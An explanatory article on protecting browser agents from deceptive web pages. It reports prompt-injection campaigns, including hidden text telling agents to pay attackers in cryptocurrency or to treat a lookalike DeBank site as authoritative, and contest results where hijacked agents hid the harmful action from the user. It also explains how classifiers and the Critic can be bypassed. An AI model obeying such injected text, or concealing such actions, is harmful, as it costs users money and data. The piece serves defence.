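# Skeptical models or structural controls: how to protect browsing agents from deceptive pages

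## How a browsing agent works and how a page can deceive it

A browsing agent is a language-model system that reads web pages and clicks, types and buys on a user's behalf. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are browsers with a built-in agent, which people use for multi-step tasks such as planning a trip, sending email or shopping. Because the agent acts on what it reads, a deceptive page can cause it to lose the user's money or expose their personal data.

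The language model at the center of a browsing agent is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text (often with images) and produces a continuation. It cannot open a page or press a button by itself, so ordinary software around it does that. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on browser agents, and Perplexity released its model and data. The study divides a typical agent into a user interface that receives the request, an agent service that contains the model, and a browsing environment where the pages load.

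### The loop

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a specific brand and model of running shoe for no more than $120. To do this, the agent repeats a cycle of observing a page, deciding on a step, and acting.

To observe, the software captures the current page in a form the model can process. This may be a screenshot, the HTML (the markup from which a browser draws the page), or the accessibility tree (a simplified list of headings, buttons and fields that browsers build for screen readers). HTML can contain text that the browser never draws, so the model may receive words that no human visitor would see. A screenshot omits that hidden text but captures everything on display, including pop-ups and advertisements.

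At each step, the software assembles the model's input, which engineers call the context window. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the steps so far and the page just captured. The model then writes the next step in a fixed format. That step may be to click a button, type text into a field, open an address or report that the job is finished.

The software reads that line and carries out the action in the browser. The page changes, the software captures it again, and the cycle repeats for the search results, product page, shoe size, cart, delivery address and payment.

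Two features of this arrangement make deception more harmful. The agent usually works in the user's browser session, where the user is logged in and may have a saved card, so a shop's server is likely to treat the agent's click as the user's. The record of earlier steps also stays in the context window, so a sentence the model read on a review page can still affect what it does at the checkout several pages later.

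### One channel for the request and the page

Most software keeps commands apart from data. For example, a website can send a database its search query separately from the words a visitor types, so those words can't become part of the query. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text coded as numbers) and runs the same computation over all of them.

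Developers try to restore the separation by marking where outside content begins and ends, and by training the model to follow the user and ignore commands in a page. Zhang and colleagues cite such training for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models. However, the markers are themselves tokens, and the model learned from examples to treat them as boundaries. That learned behavior may be strong, but nothing in the mechanism makes it impossible for a sentence from a shop's website to affect the model as a sentence from the user would.

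The agent also can't ignore the page, because it needs the page to learn what the shoe costs, whether the right size is in stock and which button leads to the cart. The model therefore has to let the page influence the agent's next step in some ways but not in others.

### Three kinds of deception

The running shoe can meet with three different misfortunes, one on each of three pages.

Page A contains a hidden instruction to send the user's card details to another site. This is an injected instruction (also known as indirect prompt injection), which is text placed in a page or other outside content so that the agent treats it as a command. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an online forum, where an attacker can leave the instruction in one comment of a long thread. Similarly, an attacker who doesn't own the shop could put the instruction in a customer review that the shop publishes.

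Attackers have tried this on live websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on two campaigns found by the security vendor Zscaler. In one, the attackers disguised a page as documentation for a Python library. The page contained instructions, in parts that people never see, for coding agents to buy a $3 license key by sending cryptocurrency to the attackers' wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page in a sandbox with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

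An injected instruction can be hard to recognize even when it is in a page's visible text. To test detectors, Zhang and colleagues assembled 14,719 sample pages, some with attacks and some without. For some of the malicious pages, they used a language model to work the attack into the visible text so that it fit the page's subject. They also added harmless elements that resemble attacks to both clean and malicious pages, because otherwise a detector could do well just by reacting to commanding language. Ordinary shop pages are full of commands, such as "add to cart", "enter your postcode" and "choose a size". The command on page A is different because it serves someone other than the user and the shop has no authority to give it.

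Page B belongs to a look-alike shop that calls itself an "official outlet" and offers the shoe at $89. That label is a false claim, an untrue statement on a page that misleads the agent without giving it an order. The agent may reason correctly that it should buy, since the shoe is the one the user named, the price is $31 under the limit, and the seller is official. Only the premise about the seller is wrong. Training the model to ignore orders from web pages doesn't prevent this mistake, because the page misleads the agent through the kind of information it went there to find.

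False claims also appear outside shopping. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a claim he had made up to show how easily this could be done. The consequences are worse when a shop is fake. TechSpot described clones of two British retailers' sites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, took orders and payment details, and delivered nothing.

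Page C is a genuine shop that will deliver the shoes, but its checkout has a pre-ticked box that adds a membership at $11.99 a month. This is a dark pattern, an interface designed to steer visitors into choices they did not intend. Every word on the page may be true, and the page contains no instructions to the agent. The agent goes wrong by leaving the box ticked. Over a year the membership costs $143.88, more than the user was willing to pay for the shoes.

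Pressure messages in online shops can also be deceptive. Tom's Guide warns shoppers about notices such as "Only 1 left!" but admits that plenty of legitimate sites use them, so such a notice doesn't help much in judging whether a shop is real. If the shop invented the stock figure, though, the notice is a false claim. It is unclear whether agents fall for the same designs as people do. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which website pop-ups that people would typically ignore distracted agents and led them off course, so a layout that is harmless to a person may still cause problems for an agent.

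One way to tell the three apart is to ask whether the agent's action would be right if everything on the page were true and sincerely meant. On page B it would be, because $89 would be a fine price if the shop really were the official outlet. On page A it would not, because even an honest shop has no business deciding that the user's card details should go to a third party. On page C everything is already true, but the purchase still includes something the user never chose.

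The agent needs different knowledge in each case. For page A, it is often enough to know where the text came from and that the user didn't ask for anything like it. For page B, the agent needs facts from outside the page, such as the manufacturer's real web address. For page C, the agent needs to know what the user wants, and the request for a shoe under $120 didn't mention memberships.

Writers on the subject do not always make these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection as bringing untrusted data into the agent's context window, typically to induce behavior the developer or user did not intend. Taken literally, that definition would also cover page B. Under a definition this broad, a defense that only stops commands could be mistaken for a defense against everything a page may do.

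### A cookie notice that is not one

Some cases are borderline. A box may look like a familiar cookie notice, with a line saying that visitors must accept to continue and an "Accept" button that actually signs them up for something or opens another site. The box makes a false claim about what it is and also prompts the agent to click.

By the test above, the fake cookie notice is a false claim. If the notice were genuine, clicking would be the right step, since a user who wants a shoe also wants the notice out of the way. The prompt to click claims no more authority than a real notice would have. The false description of what the button does misleads the agent.

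Small changes to the same box would make it a different kind of deception. If its text included an instruction to paste the user's email address into a form before continuing, it would be an injected instruction, because no cookie notice legitimately requires that. If it were a real notice with a large "Accept all" button and the option to refuse buried three screens deep, it would be a dark pattern. An observer who sees only that the agent clicked cannot tell which of these errors the model made, or whether it obeyed the words "must accept" as an order instead of evaluating them as a claim.

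The other campaign that Mascellino describes is a real case of the same kind. The attackers registered a web address closely resembling that of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid text there instructing agents to treat the site as the authoritative DeBank and rank it first. The text is written as a command, but it commands agents to believe a false claim. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the site legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, no model was fooled. One would expect this result if the models had simply believed a false claim, since outside facts corrected the error. The result would also fit a model that follows an injected instruction whenever nothing in view contradicts it, and a single vendor's test cannot separate the two explanations.

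Attackers have some choice between the forms. Whoever wrote page A could replace the order to send the card details to another site with a claim that the site is the shop's normal payment service. The harm to the user would be the same, but a model that had learned to refuse commands from web pages would now have to judge whether the claim was true.

### Fake shops in late 2026

Of the three pages, page B has the most recent evidence. Shortly before the Black Friday sales of November 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported on a test by Podqi, a firm that monitors the web for infringements of intellectual property. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands. By its count, more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. When asked about the streetwear brand Stüssy, Perplexity presented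 the fraudster's false claim as its own advice, naming a fake shop as the brand's official site and calling it "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items".

The same article reports that by November 15 Spokeo, a data aggregator, had identified 65 online stores imitating the sites of 60 brands. Harrison Tang, Spokeo's co-founder, said that AI tools let scammers build a convincing copy within hours, including the logo and product descriptions. CBS News also cites Microsoft research, according to which this now takes minutes instead of days or weeks. Tang advises checking the web address first, which takes care. The article applies the rules for the American ".us" domain to a fake Converse shop's address, although that address ends in ".com" and "us" is only a label in front of it.

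Press accounts of Podqi's study give a second, lower figure. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes the method most fully. In September 2026 Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, in two rounds, and collected 6,795 answers. About 9% of the answers contained a risky site: 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. The share fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. It was highest, at 16%, for questions about international delivery and regional shops, and in some answers the assistant invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Smaller brands fared about half as well as famous ones.

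Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to buy, 34% listed it without a warning and 9% advised against it. That works out to about one answer in twenty steering the shopper toward a risky site. The definition of risk also includes inactive sites. According to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*, Podqi flagged 718 of the 4,437 domains it examined. Of those flagged, 367 were inactive and 351 were fraudulent. An inactive site cannot take anyone's money today, but Antipov notes that a fraudster may acquire the domain later, and the assistant's old answer would then lead to a working fake shop.

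The gap between 18% and 9% remains unexplained. A broader definition of risk does not obviously explain it, since the 9% already includes dead domains and sites mentioned with a warning. The 9% deserves more weight because it was published with its sample and method, while CBS News does not state how many answers its 18% is based on. In a narrower test, Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 AI responses to queries about the log-in pages of large banks and retail brands.

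The firms that produced the counts have a commercial interest in them. Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*, a profile of Podqi by a company that had taken it into its start-up program, describes software that searches for fake shops and counterfeit listings on behalf of brands and automates the work of getting them removed. A high count of fake shops is good for that business. Spokeo's interest is less direct, but it sells information, and people worried about whom they are dealing with are likely customers. These interests don't make the counts wrong, and Podqi did publish the fall from 12% to 7%, which is unlikely to help its sales. But they are a reason to want the count repeated by someone without a commercial interest in the result.

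Podqi also examined only the answers to prepared questions, and no agent in the study went to a checkout. As Antipov points out, the results do not show how many people visited the sites or lost money. For a browsing agent, however, the step from answer to purchase is short, and taking it removes a safeguard that chatbot makers rely on. Responding to Podqi's findings, Google's spokesperson stressed that Gemini supplies links to its sources so that users can verify what it tells them, according to Daily Pakistan. A user who has handed over the whole errand, along with a payment card, may never look at those links.

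Two approaches could protect a user whose agent can spend with a card and may read pages like A, B and C. Model-level skepticism means training, prompting or supplementing the model so that it treats page content as possibly false and recognizes deception before acting. Structural control means using code outside the model to limit what the agent can spend, visit or send, so that the limit holds even when a page has deceived the model.

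## Telling model judgment apart from a structural control

Few products rely on only one of the two approaches. Google's Chrome has one model that checks another model's actions, alongside rules written in ordinary code, and in some research systems a model writes the rules that code then enforces. Three questions help to sort such cases:

- Who decides what the agent may do: a person, a fixed rule or a model?
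- What can that decider see, and can the page influence it?
- What enforces the decision?

Model-level skepticism relies on a model to judge the page. The model has to read the page to do this, so whoever wrote the page can try to influence the decision, and the protection is only as good as the model's judgment. With a structural control, a person or a fixed rule sets a limit without relying on any claims on the page, and code outside the model enforces that limit even if the page has fooled the model. A protection is structural if it would stop the harmful action without having to judge the page, even when the agent believes every word on the page and tries to follow its suggestions.

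Pupneja argues in *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing* that current browsing agents are weak because they lack this separation. In one documented case, hidden text on Reddit got a browser agent to give away two-factor authentication tokens, the one-time codes that protect a log-in.

### Three clear cases

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming, in which software that learns by trial and reward searches for attacks that work on the browser agent so that the company can patch them. When the patch is further training, the defense is model-level skepticism. The model decides what to believe while reading the page, and nothing outside it enforces that decision, so if it outputs a harmful click, the surrounding software carries it out. Telling a model in its prompt to distrust web pages works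 the same way. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes such guardrails as norms "enforced by the very entity being protected".

A page classifier, like the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, is a separate model that labels each page safe or malicious. Even if code withholds flagged pages and the agent can't overrule it, this is still model-level skepticism, because the protection depends on the classifier's judgment of text that the attacker wrote. If the classifier labels a malicious page safe, the code lets the page through. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), filters of this kind usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognizing them becomes as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

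A spending cap enforced by the card issuer is a structural control. Suppose the user who wants the running shoe sets a limit of $120 on the card. The issuer's computers decline any charge above that limit. They never receive the page, so nothing written there affects the decision. The agent can't raise the limit either, unless it has access to the user's account with the issuer. But the cap doesn't check whether the shop is genuine, so the $89 charge from page B would go through.

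### Chrome's layers

Chrome's browsing agent, auto browse, became available on January 28, 2026 as a preview for paying subscribers in the United States (Android Authority, *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot*, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the protections that Chrome's security team was building for it.

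The central component is the planner, a Gemini model that reads the page and proposes the next action. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, which directs the model to prefer user and system instructions over the page's content. Parker still calls the planner inherently vulnerable to injected instructions, because it has to read untrusted pages. The other layers exist for cases where the planner has already made a mistake.

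The User Alignment Critic is a second Gemini model that checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's stated goal before the browser carries it out. The Critic can only approve or reject the action. If it rejects one, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user. The Critic receives only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered web page. This restriction borrows from dual-LLM designs, in which a model with authority to act never reads untrusted content.

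By the three questions, the Critic is part model judgment and part structural control. A model decides, and it may decide wrongly, but it doesn't read the page itself, and the browser won't carry out an action that the Critic has vetoed. Parker claims that web content cannot poison the Critic "directly". It could still influence the Critic indirectly, because the planner reads the page and composes the action that the Critic examines. If the action's metadata include an address or text to type, an attacker may have chosen it. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contain, so it is hard to tell how much influence an attacker could have this way. The Critic can also misjudge an action without any deception, because it has less information about the page than the planner.

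The next layer limits where the agent can go. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port by which a browser tells one website from another, and Chrome's Site Isolation already keeps websites apart from each other in ordinary browsing. For the agent, the design adds two sets of origins for each session:

- From read-only origins, the agent may take in content.
- On read-writable origins, it may also click and type.

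The browser doesn't send the model any content from origins outside both sets, even when that content is in an iframe (a page embedded in another page, often an advertisement) on a listed site. In the shoe example, a review site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. An instruction hidden in a review might still mislead the planner, but the planner couldn't type the user's details into a form on the review site.

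Parker assigns the decision about which origins belong in the sets to a gating function that never sees untrusted web content. When the planner tries to open a new origin, a variant of the Critic checks whether that origin is relevant to the task, and Chrome adds it only if the model judges it relevant. The same check applies when a page itself sends the browser to a new origin. The planner cannot reach an origin outside the sets, however persuasive a page is. But because a model decides what counts as relevant, it could accept a fake shop, and the browser would then enforce a boundary that includes the fake shop.

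An address can carry private information to the site that receives it, so Chrome restricts model-generated addresses to known, public ones. It enforces this with a deterministic rule, not a model's judgment.

Chrome's user confirmations are triggered in different ways. Before the agent opens sensitive sites, such as banks or sites with medical information, Chrome checks the address against a fixed list and asks the user. It also asks before signing in through Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step. Parker's wording is more cautious here, and he compares this layer with Google's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy still needs work. A list can identify a bank's address, but recognizing that a button completes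 a purchase takes some interpretation of the page. If that interpretation is wrong, the user isn't asked, and even a user who is asked can be deceived by the page.

A classifier checks every page for injected instructions while the planner works, and blocks any action that is based on content it judges to be targeting the model. Parker says the classifier cannot flag everything.

### What Chrome has shipped since

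The first release included only part of the design. Parker writes that Google initially built a simpler version of origin gating that tracked only the read-writable set. He doesn't explain what this meant for pages the agent only reads. Either Chrome put no limit on reading, or the agent could type on every origin it could read. Either way, Chrome did not yet enforce the promised arrangement, in which data from a limited set of sites can pass only to a smaller set.

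Later accounts don't settle whether it is now. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote in August 2026 that auto browse includes the Critic, a limit to origins "strictly relevant" to the task, and explicit human approval before high-stakes actions. He does not mention separate sets of origins for reading and writing. He is also firmer than Parker about approval: Parker says the agent tries to pause, while Berschadski says Chrome requires approval as "the enforcement mechanism". He does not say what changed in between, if anything did.

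Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, has switches that control how the browser confirms navigations to new origins. One turns confirmation on. Another makes the browser ask the user instead of calling a server. A third makes it request the server's verdict but only log the answer, so the check blocks nothing. Developers often run a new check this way to find out how often it would have interrupted people. The switches show that Google built these modes, but not which of them a given user has.

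Another Chromium (2025) file lists reasons for refusing to let the agent act on an address, including bare IP addresses, links that would open another program, and lookalike domains. Parker's post does not mention lookalike domains, which matter for page B.

Companies can also set limits by hand. Google's help page for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*, describes policies that allow or block auto browse on particular addresses. An administrator writes the list of addresses, no web page can change it, and the browser enforces it, so this is a structural control on all three questions. The same page lists auto browse as unavailable to managed users, but Berschadski writes about employees using it, so the page may be out of date.

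### An address check that needs no judgment

OpenAI's Safe Url deals with the same leak as Chrome's check on addresses. When a browser requests a web address, the site's owner receives the whole address, including any text added to the end. An attacker who gets an agent to request an address containing the user's data can read that data in the site's logs, and the user may notice nothing if the request was only for an image.

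OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why an allowlist of reputable sites falls short. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a check on the first address can miss the real destination. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Safe Url therefore checks the exact address, rather than the site, against an index of the public web. A crawler, a program that scans the public web, builds this index without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address the agent wants to load is in the index, it loads automatically. If not, the agent tries another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue.

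The check compares an address with a list, so no model has to recognize private data or a hostile page. An attacker can get an address into the index by publishing it, but an address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain what the user told the assistant. OpenAI's later post says that Safe Url covers navigations and bookmarks in Atlas, as well as searches and navigations in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. It describes the system as detecting when information from the conversation would go to a third party. According to the earlier account, the system infers this danger from the fact that the address is unknown, rather than by judging the content.

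OpenAI acknowledges that the check does not establish that a page is trustworthy or free of misleading instructions. A fake shop whose address the crawler has recorded would pass. The check can also miss some of the data leaks it is meant to prevent. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023 notes that small amounts of information can still escape through addresses already in the index. The check also cannot block requests that don't pass through it. He recalls that OpenAI's earlier version was missing from the macOS and iOS apps, and he worries that not every developer at the company will know to use the new one.

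### Rules that a model writes and code enforces

A fixed rule such as "load only public addresses" suits every task, but many useful limits depend on what the user has asked for. *Sapien* (2026), a proposal for controlling general-purpose agents, uses the example of a tool that sends money. An agent asked to issue refunds needs to use it, but if the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, sending money would be theft. A rule fixed in advance has to permit both or forbid both. Several research groups have therefore had a model write new rules for each request, which ordinary code then enforces.

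*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes such a system, Conseca, built at Google. A language model receives the user's request, documentation for the agent's tools and context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's email addresses and folder names. It writes a policy that states which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, and gives a reason for each rule. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed the agent to send emails from the user's account to company addresses if the subject line contained "urgent", and forbade deleting emails. Code then checks each action against the policy. The model that writes the policy never receives incoming emails or web pages, so an attacker can't use them to influence it.

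Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with an agent that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 under a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion. Under a fixed rule against all changes it completed none, because every task required changing something. They also planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to another address. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Because this test used a single planted email in a small prototype, it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how well it works.

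That exception also shows the limits that Tsai and Bagdasarian call fundamental. A policy can be no better than the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and what the task requires. And because the model sees only trusted context, it can't foresee actions that depend on something the agent has yet to read. Shopping agents constantly face this problem, because when a user asks for a shoe under $120, nobody yet knows which shop will have it.

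Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, lets the model revise the policy as the agent learns more. This exposes the policy-writing model to untrusted content, so Progent adds a check that doesn't depend on any model. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) determines whether every call that P′ allows was already allowed under P:

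A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change that only narrows the agent's permissions takes effect at once. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted actions can therefore only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The solver can determine whether a change would expand permissions, but not whether the expansion should be approved. If a shopping agent had a payment tool, adding either the real shoe shop or the fake outlet to the permitted payees would be an expansion, and the approver would have to tell the two apart.

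AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while exposed to injected instructions meant to divert them. On this benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches their goal) from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks as before.

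These figures don't test the guarantee of monotonic confinement, which limits only unapproved expansions. In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the approver accept every expansion. The rate fell because a model, GPT-4o, wrote sensible rules and code enforced them. On AgentDojo, the first policy, written from the user's request alone, had already reduced the rate to 2.5%. When other models wrote the policies and the same code enforced them, the rate varied by model but stayed below 5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not have been asked very often.

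The failures on ASB have the same cause. Most occurred because the model included the attacker's tools in the policy when their names and descriptions were very similar to those of legitimate tools, much like the look-alike shop on page B. Shi and colleagues think a person who did not already know which tools to trust would have struggled too. Their hand-written rules, which drew on additional human insight, reduced the attack success rate to zero.

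A control can therefore enforce its limits strictly and still depend on a model's judgment to set them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point, arguing that its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that adversarial text in a tool's output may lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver detects such a relaxation, but someone still has to reject it.

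*Sapien* argues that restraining one model with rules written by another is less circular than it may look, because the policy-writing model is much less exposed to the things that make an agent go wrong. This is a good reply to the worry about deception, at least where the model works from the user's request alone, but it doesn't help with ordinary misjudgment, such as a policy that permits more than the task needs. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes having a model draft the policies while developers are building the application. The developers review and correct the policies, and code enforces them later. The model therefore does its work before any attacker's page is involved, but the developers have to anticipate what users will want.

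Progent has two further limits that matter for browsing agents. It cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, such as tricking an agent into preferring one valid product over another. It also governs only calls to named tools with text arguments. Shi and colleagues leave clicks on a graphical page for future work.

### Pages A, B and C in Chrome

Parker reports no success rates for Chrome's individual layers. The verdicts in the table below follow from the design as he describes it.

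| Layer | Page A: hidden order to send card details to another site | Page B: fake "official outlet" | Page C: pre-ticked membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own judgment | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Classifier for injected instructions | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| User Alignment Critic | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Origin gating | Probably | Unlikely | No |
| Check on generated addresses | Only if the details are in the address | No | No |
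| User confirmation | Possibly | If the user spots the fake | If the user sees the box |

Google built these layers for cases like Page A. Sending card details to an unrelated site doesn't serve the goal of buying a shoe, and the Critic can detect that from the goal and the proposed action alone. The gating function can refuse the new origin on similar grounds, though this is harder if the other site looks like a payment service, because real shops do send customers to payment services. If the hidden instruction had been to post the details elsewhere on the shop's own site, the origin sets wouldn't help, since the agent is already allowed to type there, and the Critic would be the main safeguard.

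Page B passes most of the layers because the agent appears to be doing its job. A shoe shop is relevant to a shoe purchase, so both the Critic and the gating function have grounds to approve. Keeping the page's content from them prevents its false claim from influencing them, but also leaves them without evidence that the claim is false. Protections that use facts from outside the page have a better chance of stopping the purchase. Parker says Chrome's ordinary scam detection, including Safe Browsing, continues to run alongside the agent. Chromium's rule against lookalike domains could also apply if the fake shop's address resembles that of a known brand. An administrator's allowlist would block the shop unless someone had added it. If these all fail, the user must decide at the payment step, where they see the same "official outlet" label that misled the agent.

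On page C, the Critic has nothing to veto, because it examines proposed actions and leaving a ticked box alone is not an action. Placing the order does serve the user's goal, and the shop's origin is properly in the read-writable set. Whether the user finds out about the $11.99 a month then depends on the confirmation. If the agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to finish, the user can at least see the box. If it only asks for permission to buy the shoe, the user will learn about the charge only if the agent mentions it in the request. Parker's description allows for both kinds of confirmation.

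## The argument from adaptive attackers

Even if Chrome's model-based layers stopped most attacks, that might not be enough, because the author of a deceptive page can watch how an agent responds, change the page and try again. Much of the case for limits outside the model rests on what this adaptive attacker can do. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The attacker can adapt after the developer has fixed the defense.
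2. Attempts are cheap.
3. Every learned detector errs somewhere.
4. One success is enough.
5. Therefore, learned detection cannot bound the loss.

A learned detector, in this argument, is anything that relies on training to recognize deception. It may be a separate classifier, a model that checks another model's actions, or the browsing agent's own trained habit of ignoring commands in web pages. To bound a loss is to set a maximum that holds whatever the attacker writes. For example, a total limit of $120 on the card bounds what the shoe buyer can lose through that card. A detector that stops 99 attacks in 100 makes losses rarer but doesn't bound them, because when it misses an attack, the user can lose whatever the agent has the power to spend or send.

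The conclusion is about the worst case, so it is consistent with a detector greatly reducing the average loss.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

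1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts falls to about 9.5%, but in a thousand attempts it is again about 63%. With a detector ten times better, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

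"A hundred attempts" can mean a hundred versions of a page shown to one user's agent, or one page shown to a hundred users' agents. In the second case, the expected number of victims doesn't depend on whether the agents' errors are independent. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect 100 victims. Correlation changes only the spread around that average. Agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistake, so the page may fool almost none of them or a great many.

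Against a single agent, the assumption that attempts are independent matters more, and its failure can help either side. Some goals are much harder to reach than others, which helps the defender. The evidence comes from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with several AI developers and British and US government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models with injected instructions, and 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

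Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, an average of about 324 per scenario. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios. Participants succeeded in 13. They chose their own targets, so uneven effort explains part of the difference, but some scenarios must also have been far harder than the average. An average rate can therefore overstate the chance of reaching one particular goal.

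Tries also depart from independence in two other ways that help the attacker. First, the attacker can learn from earlier tries. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an attacking model at OpenAI to use the same number of queries. The model either made separate tries or read the defender's response to each try before writing the next. Reading the responses produced more successes, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

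Reuse matters even more. Dziemian and colleagues found that only 0.5% to 1.3% of all attempts succeeded on the three Claude models. But when they replayed attacks that had worked against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Finding a working attack may take hundreds of tries, but when the attacker reuses it, p is much higher than 1%.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check the formula against a determined attacker. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, generated 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and reads a tool's reply that the attacker has edited. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls one particular, unrelated tool with the right values. Sixteen attacking agents worked in eight teams of two and shared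 notes and scores. Each could test 20 texts per scenario, for a total of up to 320 attempts.

The table shows the results when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study. The last column is a projection to 320 attempts, calculated from the formula using the p that would explain the figure at 150.

| Model under attack | Scenarios that resisted 150 attempts | Scenarios that resisted 320 attempts | Predicted at 320 if attempts were independent |
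|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% | under 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% | under 1% |

The formula fits the Flash models well. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded faster than predicted, as expected if the attackers were learning. With 100 scenarios, though, part of the eight-point difference could be chance. The last three models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

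These percentages don't transfer directly to a browser. The agents called simulated tools and visited no web pages, and Google's defenses outside the model were off. Kurakin and colleagues also chose harmless goals for the attacker, to measure whether a model respects the user's authority separately from whether it recognizes a crime. An agent that logs a false blood-pressure reading on a stranger's orders might still refuse to send card details. In a smaller test with Google's outside defenses switched on, a weaker attacker hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

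### Defenses that the attacker has already seen

Developers often test a defense on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested what happens when the attacker instead gets to respond to the defense. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took twelve published defenses of four kinds:

- prompts that remind the model what to trust
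- training on examples of attacks
- separate classifiers that filter what the model reads
- hidden checks that rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know

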